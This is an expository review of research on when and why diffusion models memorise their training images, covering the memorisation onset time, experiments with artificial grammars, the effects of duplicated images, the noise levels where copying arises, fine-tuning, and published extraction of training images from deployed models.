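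Until τ_mem, the two models generated nearly identical faces. After that, their faces grew steadily less similar to each other, while each model's images became more like its own training set. Similarity here means cosine similarity after normalising the pixel values, which is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Favero and colleagues conclude that before τ_mem both models approximate the same score, and that this score reflects the population. The agreement shows that the learned score depends little on the sample, but the score could still be wrong, because two models can share the same error.

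### How much learning agreement requires

Models can pass this test after learning rather little. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) used pretrained models from Kadkhodaie's group, each trained on 100,000 CelebA images. When two models shared the random draws that the sampler adds at each step, their images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. With different draws, it was 0.02. The starting noise made little difference. The low similarity with different draws rules out one trivial explanation, that both models always generate the same average face.

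The researchers then trained two new models on 500 butterfly images each, for 50 passes through the data. These models removed heavy noise poorly, but they also generated very similar images to each other from the same random draws.

The mean and covariance of the data explain much of the agreement between models trained on separate samples. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces. They also calculated the best linear denoiser for each set, which depends only on the set's mean and covariance. The two linear denoisers generated almost identical images, which resembled the networks' images. When they instead split the data so that the sets differed in mean or variance along one principal direction, the networks agreed much less. Any two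 large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so two models can agree substantially without having learned anything more.

The theory also predicts where models will disagree. On average, a finite training set affects the linear denoiser as if the noise variance were κ instead of σ², where

κ = σ² + (d/n) κ × average of λ/(λ + κ)

and the average runs over the variances λ of the data in all d directions. Suppose every direction has variance 1 and σ² is 0.01. With n = d, κ is about 0.105, so the denoiser treats its input as ten times noisier than it is and pulls fine detail towards the average. With n = 10d, κ is 0.011 and the effect almost disappears.

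The denoiser's output in a direction with variance λ varies between training sets in proportion to λ/(λ + κ)², which is largest at λ = κ. At low noise, two models therefore differ most in low-variance directions, which in photographs correspond to fine texture. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that U-Nets trained on disjoint sets of 100,000 CelebA images produce outputs that look alike at every noise level but differ measurably at low noise.

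### A grammar with known rules

Nobody can check directly whether a model has learned the distribution of photographs, so Favero and colleagues used strings from an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. The grammar replaces one hidden symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for L levels. Any of m pairs can replace a given symbol, and no two symbols share a pair. The researchers choose the rules at random once and then keep them fixed.

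With 16 symbols, m = 4 and three levels, each string is eight symbols long. The grammar can produce 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible sequences of that length. A program can check any generated string against the rules at each level.

Rules at the lowest level govern neighbouring symbols, while those higher up govern longer stretches. To learn a higher rule, the network has to discover that several different pairs stand for the same hidden symbol. Its only evidence is that these pairs tend to occur in the same surroundings. This correlation weakens at each level, and the network can use it only if the training set is large enough for it to stand out from chance. By an estimate that Favero and colleagues take from earlier work, level ℓ needs roughly v·m^(ℓ+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols. For a grammar with v = 16, m = 3 and five levels, this gives:

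| Level | Symbols covered by one rule | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 144 |
| 2 | 4 | 432 |
| 3 | 8 | about 1,300 |
| 4 | 16 | about 3,900 |
| 5 | 32 | about 11,700 |

Favero and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 strings from this grammar. Errors at the lower levels fell one after another, well before any copying. Errors at levels 4 and 5 became rare only when the network began to copy. The training strings obey every rule, so a copied string does too, even if the network has not learned the rules. Before τ_mem, the network had reached what the researchers call partial generalisation, where its strings were correct over short stretches but not as a whole. They see the same fault in the faces the CelebA models generated early in training, in which the parts do not always fit together.

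More data removed the fault. In the three-level grammar, which takes about 4,096 examples to learn, a network trained on 256 strings generated valid strings only by copying. Before it began to copy, a network trained on 16,384 strings broke a rule in fewer than 15 per cent of the strings it generated. When the researchers stopped training before copying began, this network also used all the rules about equally often and nearly independently of one another, as the grammar does. This is the best evidence here that a diffusion model can learn a whole distribution before it copies, although the distribution is much simpler than that of photographs.

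The researchers also repeated the disjoint-set test on the five-level grammar. Two networks trained on separate data gave similar outputs until copying began, even though both had too few examples to learn the top two levels.

### Drifting towards the training set while test loss falls

In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues found that models can begin to depend on their own training examples earlier than the test loss suggests. They trained 15 U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and compared all 105 pairs of models. At each checkpoint, every model generated 512 images from the same random numbers.

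On average across the pairs, the images were most alike after about 620 passes through the data. They then became less alike, but the test loss kept falling until about pass 1,333. At that point, some images clearly resembled training faces without copying them. The distance-ratio test flagged, on average, fewer than 0.1 per cent of samples at every checkpoint.

The learned scores changed at about the same time. The researchers gave pairs of models noised versions of the same face and compared their outputs. Whether one of the models had trained on that face made no difference early in training, but it did after the point of greatest agreement.

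They then used a similar grammar with four levels and six symbols, for which they could calculate the exact denoiser. They trained a transformer on 12,000 strings and measured the distances from its generated strings to the nearest training strings, then did the same for fresh strings from the grammar. The two sets of distances matched best some time before the test loss reached its minimum. After that, the generated strings were closer to the training set than fresh strings were.

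In another test, the researchers partly noised strings and used the model to restore them. When test loss was lowest, the model recovered training strings more often than unseen ones, although it had improved on both.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the drift to the transformer learning the grammar level by level. With 12,000 strings, it first came close to an exact denoiser for a simplified version of the grammar that omits the longest-range correlations. It had too little data to learn the rest properly, so it learned an approximation based on its training examples. Test loss still fell because that approximation was partly right. The drift lasted longer with 5,000 strings and was negligible with 70,000.

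A small example shows why the drift barely changes the test loss. Suppose a noisy string leaves a symbol equally likely to be A or B, and the training string has A. If the model raises its probability for A from the correct 50 per cent to 60 per cent, its loss on the training string (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true symbol) falls from 0.69 to 0.51. On new strings, half of which have B, the average loss rises only from 0.69 to 0.71, so a slight improvement elsewhere is enough to hide the rise.

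### The same drift without any training

Gradient descent is not necessary for this drift. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also studied a score model with a single parameter ε and no network. It picks a training string at random and keeps each symbol with probability

1/(1 + 5e^(−ε))

When the model does not keep a symbol, it replaces it with one of the other five. At ε = 0, the output is random. The model keeps about 80 per cent of the symbols at ε = 3 and about 97 per cent at ε = 5. As ε grows without limit, the model approaches pure copying.

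Instead of training a model, the researchers raised ε step by step. Test loss fell and then rose, and at its minimum the samples were already much closer to the training strings than fresh strings would be. SGD can't have caused this drift towards the training set, because it wasn't used. The same drift can arise in any model that moves gradually from a smooth distribution towards its training set, if test loss is used to choose the stopping point.

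The same result limits how much can be attributed to SGD. This model also goes through a period in which test loss falls and few samples are copies, yet it learns no rules, since each of its samples is a corrupted training string. Such a period is therefore weak evidence that SGD has found the structure of the data. The evidence that SGD can find it comes from the networks that learned the grammar's rules and could combine them in new strings.

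### Do the disjoint-set results conflict?

Favero and colleagues report that models trained on separate sets of faces agree until τ_mem, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues report that such models start to differ before test loss reaches its minimum. These findings are compatible because τ_mem in the first study is the point where training loss and test loss separate, and test loss can keep falling for some time after that.

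In the example with A and B, the model's lean towards A creates a gap of 0.2 between the two losses but barely changes the test loss. The gap should therefore appear at about the time the drift begins. Recording both losses and the disagreement between models in the same runs would test this directly.

The studies also differ in sensitivity. Favero and colleagues followed one pair of models on faces, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged over 105 pairs and still saw large differences between runs. A small early drift could easily go unnoticed in a single pair.

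| Study | Training set of each model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favero and colleagues | 2,048 faces | nearly identical images until the losses separate |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 1,024 faces | drift begins at about half the time needed to reach the test-loss minimum |
| Emmerling and colleagues | 500 butterflies | similar images if the models share random draws |
| Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan | 30,000 faces | similar images, largely predictable from mean and covariance |
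| *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* | 100,000 faces | similar to the eye, measurably different at low noise |

The results suggest that models trained on separate data share coarse structure early but differ in detail, and that with more data they share finer detail too. Comparing whole images by eye will miss most of the remaining differences.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues warn that stopping at the test-loss minimum may not protect sensitive training data well enough. If the drift begins when the losses separate, stopping then would avoid most of it but make the model somewhat less accurate.

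### Structural memorisation

Large image models also treat their training data differently from new data without copying it. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, noised training images and held-out images to the same level and measured how accurately a model restored each kind. They defined the relative gap as

G(σ) = (held-out error − training error)/training error

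If the held-out error is 1.2 and the training error is 1.0, G is 0.2. The researchers measured G in published ImageNet models and in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, some of which they retrained.

Every model had a gap between training and held-out error, mainly at intermediate noise levels. The gap grew with training time and model size, and was larger for the small CIFAR sets than for ImageNet. After long enough training, the held-out error itself began to rise.

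The gap came largely from long-range structure. When Kaiser and Kollmann made an ImageNet model denoise small patches separately and then joined them, the gap became much smaller. This resembles the grammar results, where the rules linking distant symbols needed the most data. A model may therefore learn local texture from the population while relying on particular training images for the overall arrangement.

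They also looked for this dependence during generation. At intermediate points on the sampling path, they compared the features of the model's estimate of the clean image with those of the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar held-out images of the same class. The estimates were closer to the training images, and the gap grew with training time and model size. But their similarity to the held-out images did not fall in any setting tested, so the samples were becoming both more realistic and more dependent on the training set.

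The preference is an average over many images. Kaiser and Kollmann note that it may depend on the feature network and on how they built the reference sets, and they leave open how it relates to copying in final samples or to leaks of private data.

Here too, a calculation without training reproduced the shape of the gap. Kaiser and Kollmann placed training points on a circle and blurred the empirical denoiser by δ. When the noise level σ equals δ, the blurred denoiser returns the midpoint between its input and the empirical denoiser's output at noise level √2 σ. The gap grew as δ shrank, much as it does when a network trains for longer.

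### Double descent in sample quality

Sample quality can worsen before τ_mem, so a developer who stops there may not get the best result. Before their CIFAR-10 experiments, Marion and Wu expected FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance to fall while the model generalised and to rise once it began to copy. Instead, the sliced Wasserstein distance followed the same fall, rise and second fall described earlier for FID. For part of a typical run, with 2,048 images and about 93 million parameters, the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the true one.

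Copying can't explain the rise, since copies would be close to both the training and the test images. Marion and Wu would expect ordinary overfitting to separate the curves for the two sets, so they also take the matching curves as evidence against it. That inference is weaker, because these measures barely separate the two sets even when a model copies.

They tested one explanation, that the network learns to remove heavy noise, which determines overall structure, before it learns to remove light noise, which determines detail. If so, the loss at different noise levels should improve at different times. When they split the training and test losses by noise level, they found no meaningful pattern.

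However, this check covers only noised versions of real images. During generation, the network works on images produced by its own earlier steps, and Kaiser and Kollmann found that its predictions for these differ systematically from its predictions for noised real images. An error confined to such inputs could make the samples worse without raising the loss at any noise level. To test this, researchers would have to examine the score along sampling paths while the FID is rising.

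*Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) had already described a double descent during training, so the effect is not limited to Marion and Wu's setup or to the CelebA run with a similar bump. The absence of the effect on ImageNet remains unexplained.

Urfin and colleagues found a related mismatch when they trained U-Nets of different sizes on 2,048 CelebA images and stopped each at its lowest test loss. That loss fell steadily as the networks grew, but the FID fell, rose and fell again. They conjecture that test loss is an imperfect guide to sample quality, and that stopping at the best FID would remove the rise. Until someone tests this, developers have reason to track sample quality as well as training and test loss.

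### Is the question of copying "largely resolved"?

Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise is "largely resolved" by early stopping combined with the linear law. They want theorists to turn to what models learn before τ_mem, and to how the learning process, the architecture and the shape of the data together produce samples that are new and faithful.

The change of emphasis is reasonable, since the grammar networks and the double descent both show that a model can avoid copying and still be wrong. However, the two questions are harder to separate than this position implies. Marion and Wu treat training before τ_mem as a guarantee of novelty, but in the experiments of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, a model comes to depend on its training set gradually, and some of what it learns while test loss is still falling is specific to its particular training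 examples. An account of what models learn before they copy therefore has to include the beginnings of memorisation.

The linear law also describes averages, so it does not account for rare copies. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite Imagen, which reproduced some training images almost exactly although its developers had reported no overfitting.

Memorisation is also hard to measure, and Marion and Wu list this problem first among their open questions. The usual tests look for near-duplicates of whole images, and the claim that models do not memorise is only as reliable as those tests.

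The evidence supports Marion and Wu on whole-image copies of typical examples, but there is much less evidence about weaker kinds of dependence. The grammar experiments suggest that more data reduces these too, but three training-set sizes are too few to show whether the time before the drift starts also grows in proportion to n.

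## Conditions under which the protection weakens

The linear law gives a single τ_mem for a whole training set, but a model does not start copying every image at the same time, because some images occur many times in the data, some share most of their features with others, and a text prompt can single out one image. τ_mem also averages over differences between noise levels, and the law's constant comes from small experiments.

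### Duplicated images

In the kernel argument, an image that occurs k times has a weight of k/n in the loss instead of 1/n. In the scorelet calculation, the share of noised data near that image rises from 1/n to k/n, and the share of pairs from 1/n² to k²/n², so

R ≈ C k σ^ν/n

and the bound on the learning time falls from n/σ^ν to n/(kσ^ν). This suggests that the model begins to copy the image about k times sooner. It is an inference, since Favero and colleagues assume that all training points are distinct. For the CelebA network with 32,768 images, an image repeated 98 times would have its onset at about 100,000 steps instead of 9.8 million. That is also when samples become good, so no stopping point would give good samples without risking copies of that image.

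*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) came close to testing this. A 50-million-parameter model was trained for 500,000 steps on all of CIFAR-10, with eight images repeated twice, another eight repeated eight times, and so on up to 800 times. Of 50,000 samples, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of a repeated image. If the repeats were added to the original 50,000 images, they made up only about a fifth of the training data, so the model generated them disproportionately often.

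The researchers also measured each image's critical scale, the highest noise level at which the denoiser, applied repeatedly to its own output, stays close to the starting image. The median was 0.137 for held-out images and 0.142 for training images that occurred once. It rose to about 1.04 for images with 8 copies, but only to 1.43 for those with 800.

For the exact minimiser, their formula makes this scale depend only logarithmically on the number of copies. Going from one copy to 8 in a set of 50,000 should raise it by about 11 per cent, but in the trained network it rose more than sevenfold. A threshold in training time would explain the jump, because after 500,000 steps the network would have learned the steep fields around images with 8 copies but not those around single images. This supports the k/n argument but does not confirm the factor of k, because the researchers did not record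 when copying began.

A diffusion model can memorise duplicated training images and still generalise on the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports this for models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a duplicated subset.

### Typical examples before rare ones

Even after deduplication, diffusion models are more likely to memorise some training examples than others. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that these models memorise prototypical examples before outliers. Image classifiers memorise outliers first, as one might expect, because outliers dominate the loss that remains once a model has learned the common patterns.

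The experiments used a version of the Random Hierarchy Model with strings of 16 symbols, in which the rules at one level are not equally likely. In the usual setting, the four rules for a symbol have probabilities of 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. A string's rarity is measured by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the rules that produced it. If the uneven rules are at the lowest level, each string uses eight of them, and the most likely strings are 4⁸ = 65,536 times as probable as the rarest.

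The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, the time of first appearance fell linearly as a string's log-likelihood rose. Chance matches do not explain the pattern, because a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would reproduce fewer than three training strings in 100,000 samples.

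The likely reason is that common substrings occur in many training strings, so the gradients from those strings reinforce one another. A substring shared by k strings has a weight of about k/n, just as a duplicated image does. The researchers measured this effect on half-strings of eight symbols. A model that samples fairly will sometimes generate a half-string from the training set, so they estimated the excess as

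λ = (share found in training − share expected by chance)/(1 − share expected by chance)

For example, if matches would occur 30 per cent of the time by chance but actually occur 44 per cent of the time, λ is 0.2. λ rose before any complete copies appeared, and it rose most for half-strings produced by common rules.

When the uneven rules were at the top of the grammar, however, the network did not start copying common strings earlier than rare ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network may not form a representation of the top symbol, or that their checkpoints were too far apart to show the effect.

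They repeated the test on 10,000 CelebA faces, estimating each face's likelihood from 40 labelled attributes such as baldness or lipstick. Faces with common combinations of attributes were copied earlier. The distance-ratio test should, if anything, favour the opposite result, because an unusual face is further from its second-nearest neighbour and so is more easily counted as copied. However, the attributes are a crude measure of rarity and leave out lighting, pose and background.

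The same mechanism delays memorisation in more varied datasets. Memorisation began later when the researchers gave rare rules more probability, and variation at the top of the grammar delayed it more than variation at the bottom. Before memorisation began, the models went through a phase in which they produced common features too often and rare ones too seldom. This phase lasted longer in smaller models. Early stopping can avoid it because the test loss generally started to rise beforehand, but a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely can miss the right moment.

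Rare examples are not necessarily safe either, because a model can store an image without generating it. López Amado and colleagues added photographs, house numbers and coloured handwritten digits to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1 to 32 copies of each. Images with fewer than about 8 copies never appeared among 100,000 generated samples, but the researchers could still identify many of them as training images using the critical scale. A single copy was enough for the digits, which were the most unusual additions.

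One explanation for why models rarely generate an isolated image is that it has room for its own field but carries little probability. That can't be the whole reason, since the exact minimiser would generate an image with one copy about nine times in 100,000 samples, and the trained network must have generated these images much less often than that. "Typical examples first" therefore describes what models generate, and they may store examples in a different order.

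### The dangerous noise levels

Most of the theory of τ_mem concerns low noise, but Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, traced copying to intermediate noise. They swapped a model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one trained on all 50,000 during part of the sampling path. The table gives the share of 256 samples that were copies by the distance-ratio test.

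| Noise levels exchanged | 1,000-image model, with the other model's denoiser there | 50,000-image model, with the other model's denoiser there |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | 0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Whether the samples were copies depended only on the middle range of noise levels. To locate the effect more precisely, Dodson and colleagues added noise to test images and denoised each in a single step. The model trained on 1,000 images most often returned an image close to one training image when σ was between 1.1 and 5.3, about 26 per cent of the time. It almost never did so at very low noise, whereas the exact minimiser nearly always did below σ = 0.3.

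They explain this with two quantities. The posterior weight is the largest of the weights wᵢ in the empirical score, averaged over noised training images. It is close to 1 when the best denoised guess is a single training image. The coverage is the probability that a noised new image falls where noised training images usually lie. In d dimensions, noise moves an image a distance of about σ√d, so the noised versions of one image form a thin shell around it.

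At high noise, the shells overlap and coverage is high, but no single training image dominates the guess. At low noise, one image dominates, but the shells are small and separate, so a noised new image almost never lands in one, and training barely constrains the network's output for it. Coverage and the dominance of a single image are both high only at intermediate noise levels, so that is where the network learns to return individual training images for inputs it will meet during sampling.

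This agrees with the kernel theory better than it first appears, because "low noise" in that theory means a σ well below the distance between training points. The thresholds Dodson and colleagues calculate for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images imply a typical nearest-neighbour distance of about 22, so a σ between 1 and 5 is fairly low by that standard. The scorelet bound also implies that a network should fit the empirical score first at the upper end of this range. At much higher noise, there is little difference between the two scores for the network to learn.

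The single-step test also starts from new images, whereas the theory concerns whether a network has learned the field around a training image. A network could therefore have learned those fields at very low noise and still pass the test at that noise level. Passing the test would hardly matter during sampling once the middle stage had brought the sample close to a training image.

The switching experiment by Bertrand and colleagues points to the same range. Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.4, the interval that determined whether samples were novel, the ratio of noise to data falls from 4 to 1.5. With pixels on the same scale, these ratios correspond to values of σ inside the danger zone.

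Dodson and colleagues then left the noise levels where copying arises out of training. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, omitting σ from 1 to 5 reduced copying from 78.8 to 0.7 per cent and improved the FID from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 CelebA faces, omitting a quarter of the noise steps reduced copying from 75 to 9 per cent, though omitting other ranges gave a better balance between copying and image quality. The method is in effect early stopping applied only at the omitted levels. For ordinary early stopping, the results suggest also comparing training and held-out loss at intermediate noise levels, since a check at one low level may detect memorisation late.

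### Fine-tuning on small collections

Fine-tuning often makes many passes over a small training set. In the Stable Diffusion experiment by Favero and colleagues, the final checkpoint produced recognisable replicas of training images after 512 passes.

People who customise a model often have far fewer images. They commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *T-LoRA* (2025) describes an example in which the aim was to teach a model one object, a cat. After 200 steps of ordinary LoRA training on pictures of the cat, the output included a flower from the training set, but the cat was still wrong. This resembles the closing of the window at small n, except that the model copied a background detail rather than a whole picture.

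Larger fine-tuning sets give more protection. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes memorisation in LoRA as relatively weak under standard conditions, so the researchers repeated chosen images to produce it reliably. *Broken Memories* (2026) likewise used a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on 120,000 different images and another 200 repeated 200 times each, so the repeated images made up a quarter of the training data.

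A model's outputs can also reveal which images it trained on before it starts copying them. In *GenAI Confessions* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 100 of their own images for 100 steps. They then added noise to an image and had the model regenerate it. The results stayed closer to the original for images from the training set, and this difference was enough to show that the model had trained on them. After 1,000 steps, the output resembled the starting image almost regardless of how much noise they added.

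### Copies from deployed models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that large public models reproduce some of their training images. Their main target was Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had 890 million parameters and, by their count, 160 million training images. They compared image features to find near-duplicates and selected the 350,000 most-duplicated examples. They then generated 500 images from each example's caption, 175 million in total.

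A model that generates new images should produce different ones from different random starts. The researchers therefore flagged a caption if at least 10 of the 500 images generated from it were nearly identical. In total, they extracted more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. These included company logos and photographs of identifiable people.

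That is a small number for 350,000 captions, and the search covered the images most likely to be copied. It did not measure how often the model copies images that occur only once in the training data. The criterion for copying was also strict, since a new picture of Barack Obama did not count even if he was recognisable.

Captions increase the risk much as duplicates do. López Amado and colleagues show that, for the exact minimiser, a caption changes the weights of the training images as extra copies would. A caption that belongs to only one image can give that image nearly all the weight, however large n is. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the caption's effect on the critical scale distinguished memorised image–caption pairs from controls almost perfectly.

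Later work has identified more cases. Majhi and Bagchi used a benchmark of 3,000 prompts that trigger memorised images in the same model. They could still retrieve 61 of the original images, which accounted for 1,826 of the prompts, or about 30 per image. A count of prompts can therefore greatly overstate the number of copied images.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) distinguishes verbatim copies from template copies, which keep a training image's layout but change details such as colours or textures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, but it still found template copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0. One would expect this from the k/n argument, although the newer models differ in other ways too.

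Deduplication has not removed every trace of memorised images. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an attack that had recovered templates from version 1.4. In some cases the model no longer reproduced the full template but still reproduced an element, such as a person in a particular pose, that the researchers could match to the source image.

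### From small experiments to large runs

A developer who trains a model on 160 million images for a million steps, with 2,048 images per batch, makes about 13 passes through the data. In the small experiments, memorisation began after anywhere from about 16 passes in the Stable Diffusion fine-tuning to about 154,000 on CelebA, so the model would train on a typical image too few times to copy it. It would train on an image with 100 duplicates about 1,300 times, which is well inside that range.

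The margin before a model memorises the typical image depends on whether steps or passes determine when memorisation begins, on which Favero and colleagues disagree with Marion and Wu. The fine-tuning result can be read as one step per image or as 16 passes through the data. With 160 million images and batches of 2,048, memorisation would begin after 160 million steps on the first reading and 1.25 million on the second. A large run could never reach the first figure but might reach the second.

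The exponent also matters more over this range, because 160 million images is nearly 10,000 times as many as 16,384. If τ_mem grew as n^0.9 instead of n, memorisation would begin 2.5 times sooner than a linear extrapolation predicts, and with an exponent of 0.81 almost six times sooner. Large models are also wider than those in most of the experiments, which makes memorisation begin earlier. Marion and Wu acknowledge that it is not entirely clear whether their findings scale to larger models and datasets.

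Fine-tuning may be a poor guide in the other direction, because the model already makes good images and only has to learn what is specific to a few thousand new ones. I think the extrapolation is reliable enough to explain why most output of large models is new, but not to decide when to stop training on a dataset of that size.

### One person's image

If a developer stops training at the average τ_mem, few generated samples are copies, but the average does not show whether the model has memorised a particular person's photograph. Memorisation of a photograph may begin earlier if it appears on many websites, resembles many other portraits, or has a rare name in its caption.

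A test on random samples is unlikely to show whether a model has memorised a particular photograph. If the model generates the photograph once in a million samples, a test with 10,000 samples will miss it 99 per cent of the time, while a service that produces a million images a day will output it about once a day. A prompt that names the person in the photograph could make copies far more frequent. Even if 100,000 samples contain no copy, the model may still have stored the image. In the experiment with added images, about a quarter of the ordinary photographs that never appeared in the samples still had a critical scale above a threshold that only 5 per cent of images outside the training set exceeded.

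Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee that no single example can change the model much. This lowers image quality, and in their 2023 experiments Nasr and colleagues found no existing privacy technique with an acceptable trade-off between privacy and image quality.
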